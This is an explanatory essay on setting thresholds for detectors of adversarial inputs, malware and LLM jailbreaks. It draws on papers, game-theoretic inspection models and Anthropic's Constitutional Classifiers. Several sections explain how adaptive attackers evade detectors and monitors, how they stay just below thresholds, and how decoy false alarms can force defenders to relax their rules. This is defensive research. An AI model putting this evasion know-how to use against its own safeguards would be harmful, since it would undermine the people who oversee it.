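On Llama-3, MTK has the higher AUROC, but the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks at a 1% false-alarm budget. On Llama-2, windowed perplexity has an AUROC only slightly better than chance, but it catches more attacks than MTK at the 1% budget because it catches every SAA prompt. The linear probe's average detection rate of 41.6% was the highest at that budget for any detector that monitors a model's internals, on any of the four models.

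AUROC still helps explain why a detector missed an attack. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it ranked nearly all of these attacks below the harmless prompts, and no threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate would catch them. MTK's AUROC for the same attack was 0.918, so its ranking was good overall, but the attacks scored below the threshold needed to keep false alarms within the limit.

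### Sweeping the threshold

To see what another threshold would achieve, the operator can repeat the test at several settings. Yun and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-10 detector, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers:

| False alarm rate | FGSM detected | PGD detected | CW detected | AutoAttack detected | Ordinary pictures classified correctly and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
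| 5% | 84.8% | 99.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 94.1% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 89.9% | 84.7% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 71.7% |

The attack with the lowest detection rate is FGSM at a false alarm rate of 5% and AutoAttack from 10% onwards. Going from 5% to 10% raises the lowest detection rate by about five points but loses four points on ordinary pictures. Going from 10% to 25% raises it by only two more points and loses another thirteen on ordinary pictures. Someone who tested only FGSM would have seen a five-point gain from the increase to 25% and might have thought it worthwhile.

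In a separate FGSM sweep, the same researchers got 86.8% at the 5% setting instead of 84.8%, so differences of a point or two between settings may not be meaningful.

Text detectors show a similar pattern. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built one for attacks that replace a few words in a text to change a classifier's answer. It removes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's logits change, because a replaced word often turns out to be holding up the wrong answer. A small model converts these measurements into a probability that the text is an attack. The researchers tried four thresholds on film reviews:

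| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 97.6% | 14.1% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 17.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 cut the share of attacks missed from 4.8% to 1.6% and raised the false alarm rate by 7.2 percentage points. Mosca and colleagues describe this as a minor drawback, since their precision figure fell only from 92.5% to 91.5%. That figure matches an average of the share of alarms that are real and the share of unflagged reviews that are harmless. The share of alarms that are real fell from about 90% to 85%, but a rise in the other share offset most of that fall.

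Half the reviews in the test were attacks, so even the 85% figure is far too optimistic for most uses. If one review in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of alarms would come from attacks at either threshold. Among 100,000 reviews, the lower threshold would catch about three more of the 100 attacks than the higher one and raise about 7,200 more false alarms.

Mosca and colleagues recommend the lower threshold particularly where attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. Low harm from false alarms is a reason to lower the threshold, but under the cost rule, rare attacks are a reason to raise it.

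### Letting the attacker choose the best attack for each input

A detector's overall detection rate can be lower than its rate against even the most effective single attack, because an attacker can try several attacks on the same input and keep whichever one works. Three attacks that each get 10% of malicious files past a detector will together get 10% through if they all work on the same files, and 30% if they each work on different files.

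In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) scored malware detectors in this stricter way. They built 37 versions of a system modelled on commercial antivirus products. The system first compares a file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. A machine learning model then examines the file without running it. If necessary, the system runs the file in an isolated environment and a second model analyses its behaviour.

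The researchers tuned all 37 versions to a false alarm rate of about 1%. They then altered 700 malicious programs with several attacks and counted a program as detected only if the system caught every altered copy.

This changed which version looked best. One of the fastest of the 37 versions caught about 96% of unaltered malware, nearly as much as the best one. It saved time by accepting files without running them if the first model rated them at most 3.7% likely to be malicious. Under attack, it was among the least robust. An attacker could get past the whole system by fooling the first model alone, and the behaviour model, which had trained on only 3,373 examples, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

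One version ran every file that the earlier stages hadn't identified, and it was the most robust against nearly every kind of attacker. It took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. A company that compared the versions only on unaltered malware would have seen little reason to accept the delay.

In that most robust version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when he did. Ponte and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker would know the signatures, because antivirus companies often install them on customers' computers, where he can extract them.

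Real attackers could do better than the researchers did. The researchers aimed their attacks at the early stages and then tried the results on the full system, because testing every attempt on the full system would have taken too long. They also had no working tools for attacking the behaviour model. Their detection rates are therefore upper limits on the systems' robustness.

### Testing against attackers who know the detector

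An adaptive attacker designs inputs to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors of adversarial images against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know that a detector existed. The second knew the detector's type and training method but didn't have the trained detector. The third knew everything about the detector.

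All ten detectors failed against attackers who targeted them. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits from an attacker who didn't know about it. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, and the alterations had to be only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool a network with no detector.

Some detectors failed even against attacks that didn't rely on knowledge of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack, six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than people had believed. On CIFAR-10, the detector that had worked well on digits had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of adversarial ones.

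The detectors relied on traits that existing attacks happened to share. The people who designed those attacks were not trying to evade a detector, so they had no reason to avoid them. Carlini and Wagner showed that an altered image can fool a classifier without having these traits.

Training a detector on more attacks only partly solves the problem. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) reports that one detector trained on known attacks worked well against those but poorly against an unknown strategy. Mosca and colleagues trained a text detector on one attack and it caught 95% to 97% of three others, but all four attacks replace words. They left adaptive attacks for future work.

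A detector may withstand an adaptive attack only because the attack was weak. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking a detector in the most obvious way often made it look much more robust than it was. The faulty original test of Deep Neural Rejection, described earlier, also overstated that detector's robustness.

The results for the layer-inconsistency detector show how much the choice of attacker matters. The rates below are the shares of attacked pictures that the system either flagged or classified correctly. All the attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

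| Attack | What the attacker uses | Defended at a 5% false alarm rate | Defended at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The classifier | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| SimBA | Only the classifier's outputs | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | The classifier and the detector | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| End-to-end PGD | The classifier and the detector | 20.7% to 23.4% | 68.5% to 74.8% |

Each column uses a single threshold. At the 5% setting, the detector stops 99.3% of attacks that don't take it into account, but less than a quarter of those that do. Even if it flagged half of all ordinary pictures, it would still miss at least a quarter of the pictures attacked in this second way.

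The detector did far better when paired with an adversarially trained classifier. Together they defended about 93% of images against end-to-end PGD at the 5% setting. Yun and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work, so this figure could also fall.

Miller and colleagues argue that testers sometimes assume the attacker knows too much. They find it plausible that he knows the classifier completely, but less plausible that he also knows everything about the detector that guards it. The objection is fair if the operator keeps the detector on her own servers and can change it. It is weaker when the detector runs on the customer's computer, as antivirus software often does, or when anyone can download it.

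An operator can report results for attackers with several levels of knowledge, rather than relying on one assumption about what they know. If detection is 99% against an uninformed attacker and 20% against a fully informed one, the difference shows how much she depends on keeping the detector secret. Tehabsim and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors only against uninformed attackers, using published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors. Human testers can also act as adaptive attackers, as they did for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which a later section covers.

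### Checking a strong claim against known classifiers

Tramèr's method converts a robust detector into a slow classifier that withstands changes half as large. A reader can sometimes use this to tell that a claim of robust detection is doubtful without running any attacks.

To see why the conversion works, suppose a detector withstands any change of up to 8 levels to a picture. An attacker alters the picture by 4 levels, and the detector flags the result. The classifier then searches within 4 levels of the altered picture for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the original is in range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the detector must label it correctly.

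The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

Tramèr argues that the classifier's existence is surprising even if it is too slow to use, because researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time. The evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robustness, and the conversion needs no more data than the detector did.

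We can apply this check to the layer-inconsistency detector. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the system handled 88.7% of ordinary pictures correctly and defended 99.3% of those attacked with PGD. If no attack could do better than PGD, the system would handle at least 88% of pictures correctly both before and after an attack. That would imply a classifier that withstands changes of 4 levels on 88% of pictures, well above the 79% in Tramèr's comparison. A better attack is much more likely to exist, and end-to-end PGD turned out to be one.

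Tramèr found that the best certified detectors, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, performed almost exactly as the conversion predicts from the best certified classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector's proven error was within 3 percentage points of the prediction. This suggests that the implausible results came from weak tests, not from a special advantage of detection.

Passing the check shows only that the claim made for a detector is no more surprising than existing results; the detector may still not work. The check also requires a measure of how far an attacker can alter an input, and a good record of how much alteration classifiers can withstand. Image researchers have both, but there is no agreed limit on how far a jailbreak prompt may change, so a buyer of a jailbreak detector has to judge it by how it performs against attacks.

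### How much a few misses can show

A good detector may miss very few of the attacks in a test, which makes its miss rate hard to measure. If 3 attacks in 500 get through, the measured rate is 0.6%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%. Someone who sends 10,000 such attacks could expect about 12 to 170 successes. If none of the 500 gets through, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

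False alarm rates are usually easier to measure because ordinary inputs are plentiful. Yun and colleagues counted 279 false alarms among 5,000 ordinary pictures, a rate of 5.58%, with an interval from 4.98% to 6.25%. The top of that interval is only about a quarter higher than the bottom, whereas the top of the interval for 3 misses in 500 is about 14 times the bottom.

Splitting the attacks by kind makes each sample smaller. One version of PAP had only 19 prompts, and MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2. That is a detection rate of 74%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 88%.

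Small samples also exaggerate the worst result. Suppose a detector catches 80% of every kind of attack and is tested on twelve kinds, with 20 examples of each. About two times in three, at least one kind will show a detection rate of 65% or less by chance alone. The operator should test the apparent weak spot again with fresh attacks before redesigning the detector around it. The SAA result on Llama-3, with one detection in 500, is far too low to explain this way.

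Testing on many attacks can reveal little if the attacks are nearly identical. The 500 SAA prompts all carried the same underlying request, so it was unclear whether the detector was missing the attack or just that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built another 850 prompts, each with a different request. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, almost the same rate as before.

The usual interval also leaves out uncertainty in the threshold. For SAA on Llama-2, the 57 detections in 500 give an interval from 9% to 15%, yet a threshold that flagged 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts would have caught every attack. To include this uncertainty, the operator can repeatedly draw new calibration samples from ordinary traffic, recompute the threshold for each, and record how much the detection rate for each attack changes.

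## Setting a threshold against an attacker who reacts to it

The cost rule treats the base rate of attacks as fixed, but it can change with the threshold. If the operator relaxes the threshold, attackers may notice and attack more often, and if she tightens it, some may give up. An estimate of the base rate made under the old threshold can therefore be wrong under the new one.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether someone stays at home, but police patrol more when more people speed, so a driver can't treat the chance of meeting them as fixed.

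### A game with two settings

Suppose an operator chooses between two settings each day. With the strict setting, she loses 4 to false alarms and stops every attack. With the lenient one, she loses 1, plus another 10 if someone attacks. The attacker gains 10 from a success, loses 5 if caught and gets 0 by staying away. Neither side knows what the other has chosen that day.

| | Attack | No attack |
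|---|---|---|
| Strict | Operator pays 4, attacker loses 5 | Operator pays 4, attacker gets 0 |
| Lenient | Operator pays 11, attacker gains 10 | Operator pays 1, attacker gets 0 |

If the operator is always strict, the attacker stays away, and she could save 3 a day by being lenient. If she is always lenient, he attacks every day, and she would do better to be strict. An operator who applied the cost rule to last month's base rate could keep switching between strict and lenient forever.

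The two sides can settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Here both sides have to choose at random. If the operator is strict with probability *s*, the attacker's average gain from an attack is 10(1 − *s*) − 5*s*, which is zero when *s* is two thirds. If attacks come with probability *a*, the operator's average loss under the lenient setting is 1 + 10*a*, which equals the strict setting's 4 when *a* is 0.3. At equilibrium, the operator is therefore strict two thirds of the time, attacks come on 30% of days, and an attack succeeds on one day in ten.

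Suppose false alarms become more expensive, so the strict setting now costs 6. The operator still uses it two thirds of the time, because the attacker's payoffs haven't changed and that share still makes him indifferent between attacking and not attacking. But attacks now come on 50% of days, the rate at which the lenient setting also costs an average of 6 (1 + 10 × 0.5). The operator keeps being strict two thirds of the time until the strict setting costs more than 11, when she would rather accept an attack every day.

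Heavier penalties do not reduce attacks in this example. If the attacker loses 10 when caught instead of 5, attacks still come on 30% of days, but the operator is strict only half the time. Tsebelis proved the same result in a model of crime, where a larger penalty leaves the crime rate unchanged and reduces how often the police enforce the law.

At equilibrium the operator pays 4 a day on average, which is no better than being strict every day. Randomising saves her money only if she can commit to a schedule and convince the attacker that she will keep to it. If she is strict on a random 70% of days, the attacker loses 0.5 on average per attack, so he stays away and her average cost falls to 3.1. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) reports a similar advantage for inspectors with a limited number of visits. If they commit to their random schedule, the party being inspected obeys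 the rules as long as visits remain.

The commitment is hard to keep, because on any day without an attack she could save 3 by switching from the strict setting to the lenient one. The commitment would be more believable if software drew each day's setting and staff couldn't override it.

### Choosing among many thresholds

Most attackers can also choose how aggressive to be. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which each visitor to a system is an attacker with a fixed probability *p* and otherwise an ordinary user. The attacker picks an attack worth *R* to him, and the defender picks a rule for which behaviour to flag. Their payoffs are:

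- Attacker: *R*, minus a detection cost c_d if the defender flags him
- Defender: minus the attacker's payoff, minus c_fa × false alarm rate × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Here c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and the last factor is the number of ordinary users per attacker. The attacker keeps *R* even if the defender flags him, for example, when a malicious app makes money before the app store removes it.

Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on *R*, so the score should measure how much the attacker would gain from the behaviour. In most cases the defender has to pick the threshold at random, because an attacker who knew a fixed threshold would stay just below it.

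In one example, a visitor can access a valuable server up to 100 times. One visitor in five is an attacker, who gains 1 per access and loses 120 if detected. The other visitors access the server 20 times on average, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. At equilibrium, the defender chooses each threshold from 24 to 100 accesses with probability 1/120 and flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time.

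| Accesses | Chance of being flagged | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 23 | 0% | 23 |
| 24 | 0.8% | 23 |
| 50 | 22.5% | 23 |
| 100 | 64.2% | 23 |

Each extra access above 23 adds 1 to both the attacker's reward and his expected penalty for detection, so he has no reason to prefer 100 accesses to 24. In general, the defender chooses each threshold in the range with probability equal to the extra reward at that step divided by the penalty for detection, so a step with a larger extra reward needs a larger increase in the chance of detection.

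The attacker, in turn, imitates ordinary users who access the server unusually often. Above 23 accesses, his probability of choosing each level is proportional to theirs, scaled up so that the likelihood ratio at each level equals the cost rule's cutoff. Under that rule, the defender is then indifferent between flagging and not flagging.

With these numbers, the detector cuts the average attacker's accesses from 100 to about 25, mostly by deterring attempts. It catches only about 2% of attackers, so it would look like a failure in an ordinary test.

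Randomising also reduces the defender's losses here. If she used a fixed threshold and the attacker always stopped one access short of it, her best threshold would be 32 accesses, and she would lose about 33 per attacker, including false alarms. With the random thresholds she loses about 25.5.

A higher false alarm cost loosens the thresholds in this game, unlike in the game with two settings. If the cost doubles to 280, the lowest threshold rises from 24 accesses to 26. Each threshold still in the range keeps its probability of 1/120.

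### When the attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails can often try again. If the miss rate is 5% and his attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

On average, though, he sets off 19 alarms before his first success. An operator who counts alarms per account can use them to stop him. The table assumes that the attacker continues until he succeeds or loses the account, and that a harmless account makes 50 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm.

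| Operator closes the account at | Attackers who succeed first | Harmless accounts closed |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 5.0% | 39.5% |
| Second alarm | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Third alarm | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Fifth alarm | 22.6% | 0.01% |

Closing accounts at the third alarm stops about 86% of these attackers and affects few harmless users. The count needs a time limit, because otherwise almost every harmless account would reach three alarms within 1,000 requests. The attacker can also open new accounts, and needs about seven accounts on average to succeed, so the protection depends on how expensive accounts are and whether the operator can link them.

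Counting alarms ignores how suspicious each input was. Cárdenas compared two ways of catching devices that cheat on a wireless network by not waiting long enough before they transmit. DOMINO, an existing system, counts suspicious readings and raises an alarm when the count passes a limit. The sequential probability ratio test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of all the observations and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. The sequential test gave a better trade-off between quick detection and rare false alarms at every DOMINO setting tested.

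Real attempts are rarely independent. A detector with a fixed threshold usually gives the same input the same result, so resending a flagged input rarely helps. An attacker who rewrites the input after each alarm may learn what avoids detection, and can then reuse the successful version. The true chance of success in 20 attempts could therefore be well below or well above 64%.

Randomizing the threshold can make it more useful for an attacker to repeat an input. If the operator draws a new threshold for every request, a third of the draws are lenient, and alarms have no consequences, an attacker who sends the same input five times has an 87% chance of meeting a lenient threshold at least once. The operator should keep each draw for a whole day or a whole account, or penalize the attacker for every alarm.

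Some checks are too expensive to run every day, so the operator also has to decide when to use them. In von Stengel's model, an inspector tries to catch a thief who may steal several times, and the first detection ends the game. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in ten days, and the thief loses as much if caught as he gains from a successful theft. The inspector should visit on the first day with probability 1/11, on the second with probability 1/10 if he still has the visit, and so on. The best schedule doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so the inspector can follow it even though he can't see them.

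### Preparing for the worst attack or estimating the actual one

An operator who can't predict the attacker may want to limit the worst-case damage. A minimax detector does this by minimizing the largest possible expected loss.

Cárdenas gives an example in which devices on a wireless network check whether their neighbours forward messages. The check wrongly accuses honest neighbours 50% of the time and catches 75% of violations. If both errors are equally bad, the operator should ignore a random fifth of the check's accusations. The false alarm and miss rates are then both 40%, so the attacker can't raise the overall error rate by changing how often he attacks. If the operator acted on every accusation, the error rate could reach 50%.

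A defense designed for the worst case can be overly cautious when most attacks are weaker. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) studies a classifier that receives a list of noisy numbers. The classifier is given the average list for each of two classes, and these averages are negatives of each other. The attacker can shift each number by up to ε.

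The minimax detector ignores every number whose average is smaller than ε, because a full-strength attack could reverse the average's sign. It gives the remaining numbers less weight the closer their averages are to ε. The generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT) estimates the attack from the input. For each class, it finds the permitted attack that best fits the numbers and measures the remaining mismatch. It then picks the class with the smaller mismatch.

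The GLRT does better under weak attacks because it can still use the numbers that the minimax detector ignores. *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT*, by the same researchers, gives an example in which ε is 1 and 18 of the 20 numbers have an average size of 0.9, so the minimax detector uses only the other two. With no attack, the minimax detector gets 6% of inputs wrong, while the paper's approximate formula gives about 0.1% for the GLRT. Under a full-strength attack, the minimax detector's error rate is 44%, and no other detector can guarantee a lower one.

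As the lists get longer, the GLRT's performance under the worst attack approaches that of the minimax detector, which makes it attractive when attacks vary in strength. But Puranik and colleagues assume that the defender knows both averages, the noise distribution, and the attacker's limit. A defender using a jailbreak detector would rarely know these.

### False alarms on purpose

*Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that in arms control, both the inspector and the inspected country want to avoid false alarms. An attacker, however, may want to cause them. Cárdenas describes an intruder who finds a flaw in a detection rule and sends network traffic that triggers the rule but looks harmless to the person who checks the alarm. If that person decides the rule is unreliable and relaxes it, the intruder can then send the real attack.

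The attacker's decoys need to score about as high as the attack he is planning. Suppose an operator allows 100 false alarms a day and the attacker sends 300 decoys with scores around 0.8. To get back within her limit, she has to raise the threshold above 0.8, which also lets through real attacks with that score. A later section explains how automatic threshold adjustment can fail in the same way.

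In the game with two settings, if decoys raise the cost of the strict setting from 4 to 8, the attacker attacks on 70% of days instead of 30%. His average gain is still zero because the operator still uses the strict setting two thirds of the time. If the attacker can raise the cost above 11, the operator switches to the lenient setting permanently and he gains 10 every day. He will try this only if the decoys are cheap enough.

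Before relaxing a threshold, the operator should check whether a few accounts or one repeated pattern caused most of the new false alarms. If so, she can limit those accounts or fix the faulty rule without changing the threshold for everyone else.

The operator can also plan for decoys in advance, using the method by which Cárdenas chose the higher threshold for the buffer overflow detector. Suppose she thinks an attacker could trigger false alarms on a share α of the harmless events that would normally pass, and hide a share β of the attacks she would normally catch. She then chooses the threshold from a worse ROC curve, replacing each false alarm rate F with α + F(1 − α) and each detection rate D with D(1 − β). If α is 1% and β is 10%, a false alarm rate of 1% rises to about 2%, and a detection rate of 90% falls to 81%.

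### When the operator misjudges the attacker

Choosing a random schedule requires knowing how much a success is worth to the attacker. Suppose the operator in the game with two settings commits to being strict 70% of the time, but a success is worth 20 to the attacker instead of 10. He attacks every day, and her average loss is 6.1, compared with 4 if she were always strict. Being strict 85% of the time would deter him in either case, with an average loss of 3.55, so a cautious operator should leave a wide margin for error in estimating his gain.

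An attacker may also ignore incentives, for example by running a script that attacks every day. The operator then loses 6.3 a day under the equilibrium schedule. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, by contrast, the equilibrium strategy limits the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker does. This guarantee relies on their assumption that the defender gains exactly what the attacker loses when she detects him. They acknowledge that their payoffs don't suit spam filtering, where a blocked message earns the spammer nothing.

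Attackers don't have to calculate an equilibrium to behave roughly as these models predict. Tsebelis argues that the same result can arise if each side repeats whatever has worked better so far. But attackers do need some way to notice that the threshold has changed. In a test by Dritsoula and colleagues, a defender started using a second feature to identify attackers. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know about the feature, but most of the gain disappeared once the attacker adapted.

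Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that firms usually have lower costs when they set detectors using game theory than when they use a fixed base rate, but that attackers' payoffs are harder to estimate than the base rate. In a reply to a later version of that work, van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, argue that ordinary decision analysis often works just as well if it includes the opponent's reaction. For each candidate threshold, the operator predicts how often and how aggressively people would attack and calculates the resulting cost, then picks the threshold with the lowest cost. In the game with two settings, the cost is 4 for always strict and 11 for always lenient. The operator can also include random schedules, such as the 85% one, among the candidates.

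## Using more than one threshold

A system can respond to an alarm by logging the input, running a second check, passing the request to a weaker model, asking a person to review it, or blocking it. A false alarm that only adds a line to a log does almost no harm, while one that blocks a nurse's question can do a lot. An operator with several responses to choose from should therefore give each its own threshold.

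### Matching thresholds to responses

In the earlier example, a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms and one request in 100,000 is an attack. If blocking is the only response, the operator should block any request with a likelihood ratio above about ten.

Now suppose she can also send requests to a weaker model. For a harmless user this is a fifth as bad as a block, and for an attack it prevents 80% of the harm. Compared with answering normally, the weaker model costs 0.2 per harmless request and saves 8,000 per attack, so it pays once the odds of an attack exceed 1 in 40,000. Moving from the weaker model to a block costs another 0.8 and saves another 2,000, so it pays once the odds exceed 1 in 2,500. Dividing by the base rate gives the thresholds:

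| Likelihood ratio of the score | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Answer normally |
| 2.5 to 40 | Use the weaker model |
| Above 40 | Block |

Adding the milder response lowers the score at which the system first steps in from 10 to 2.5, and raises the score at which it blocks from 10 to 40. The milder response is worth adding only if the percentage of harm it prevents is larger than its cost as a percentage of a block's cost. If the weaker model prevented just 10% of the harm, it would not be the best choice at any score.

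Responses can also apply to a whole account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, an account that reaches certain risk thresholds may get extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for vetted access, restricted access or a ban. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, the model also refuses most of the ambiguous cybersecurity requests it normally allows. The cost rule supports this stricter treatment because attacks are more common among such accounts.

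### How a cascade works

Responding to an alarm with a second check does little harm if the alarm is false, because the user may never notice the check. In a cascade, a fast first stage scores every input and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage, which decides whether to block.

Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless inputs and 98% of attacks, and the second stage, tested alone, flags 1% and 95%. The system blocks an input only if both stages flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

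- False alarm rate: 5% × 1% = 0.05%
- Detection rate: 98% × 95% = 93.1%

Out of a million harmless inputs, the first stage escalates 50,000 and the second blocks 500 of those. This is a twentieth of the false alarms the second stage would raise alone, but the cascade's detection rate is about two percentage points lower. The operator can lower the second threshold to make up for the lost detections and still raise fewer false alarms than the second stage alone.

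Escalation also means that attacks make up a larger share of the inputs the second stage examines. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, about one in 5,100 escalated inputs is an attack. Among inputs that both stages flag, about one in 55 is an attack, which starts to be practical for a human reviewer.

Assuming independence is optimistic, though. A chemist's question about toxic gases may trigger both stages for the same reason. On its own, the second stage would flag 10,000 of the million harmless inputs. If half of those are among the 50,000 that the first stage escalates, the system blocks 5,000 harmless inputs instead of 500. If all of them are, it blocks 10,000, and the first stage has prevented no false alarms. Correlated misses, however, slightly improve detection, which rises to 95% if the second stage also misses every attack that the first stage misses.

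A system can instead raise an alarm when *either* detector flags an input, which tends to catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. With these two detectors and independent errors, it would catch 99.9% of attacks and flag 5.95% of harmless inputs. If the detectors miss the same attacks, detection can be as low as 98%, the same as the first detector alone.

An operator can estimate the correlation by running both stages on the same calibration set and counting the harmless inputs that both flag. She should do the same with attacks.

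If the first stage misses an attack, the attack never reaches the second, but a first-stage false alarm uses only some extra computation. The first threshold should therefore be set to catch nearly all known attacks without sending the second stage more inputs than it can process. The second threshold has to keep refusals within the false alarm budget. The first stage can also block an input by itself when it is very confident. In the malware systems of Ponte and colleagues, each model accepted files below one cutoff, rejected those above another and forwarded the rest.

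### Averaging two detectors' scores

A cascade that blocks only when both stages flag an input loses information, because it treats a barely suspicious score the same as an extreme one. Averaging the scores keeps that information, but the benefit again depends on how often the detectors make the same mistakes.

Suppose each detector gives harmless inputs scores with a mean of 0 and attacks scores with a mean of 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the two detectors' scores have correlation ρ within each group, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2). The table shows how many attacks the average catches at a false alarm rate of 1%.

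| Detector | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| One detector alone | 75% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.8 | 80% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0.5 | 87% |
| Average of two, ρ = 0 | 97% |

A second detector that is nearly a copy of the first adds little, however accurate it is. An operator may do better to add a less accurate detector that works differently.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its language models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless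 queries by 0.38 percentage points.

The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four systems:

- The last-generation system has one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer.
- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, since an answer can look innocent by itself.
- The two-stage cascade has a small exchange classifier that screens everything and a larger one, about three times as expensive, that checks what the small one flags.
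- The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

Anthropic set the thresholds using WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations mentioned earlier. It calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, and gave the cascade's second stage the threshold that would flag 0.1% if that stage worked alone. Anthropic chose a threshold for the cascade's first stage that flagged the vast majority of its recorded attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

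Human testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

| System | Model guarded | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
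|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The savings in computation are the firmest result, and simple arithmetic explains most of the last step. If checking an exchange with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of computation, the cascade uses 1/3 of a unit for the small classifier plus 10% of a unit for the larger one, or 0.43 in total. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so making the larger one more efficient would save little. The probe needs very little computation because it reuses what the guarded model has already computed. In one example in the paper, a probe needs about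 a twenty-thousandth of the computation of a small separate language model. With the probe as the first stage, nearly all the computation goes to the 5.5% of traffic that is escalated, so the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eightfold saving. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The production system also uses the probe's score in the final decision. For each escalated exchange, it computes

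final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.25. If the classifier gives −2 instead, the score is 0.2. With a threshold of 0, the system would refuse the second exchange even though the larger classifier scores it as harmless.

Anthropic tested this kind of combination on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work it had not used in training. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions, so it is better suited to escalating requests than to refusing them. The probe and the larger classifier together did better than the two text classifiers together, which need more compute. Their rankings of the attacks were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, which is consistent with the averaging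 example. Anthropic chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used for the comparison, so the results look slightly better than they should. For the probe and the larger classifier, equal weights worked almost as well.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the production system in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. So the second stage would have cleared all but about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

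Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for the last-generation system in the table. The production system refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

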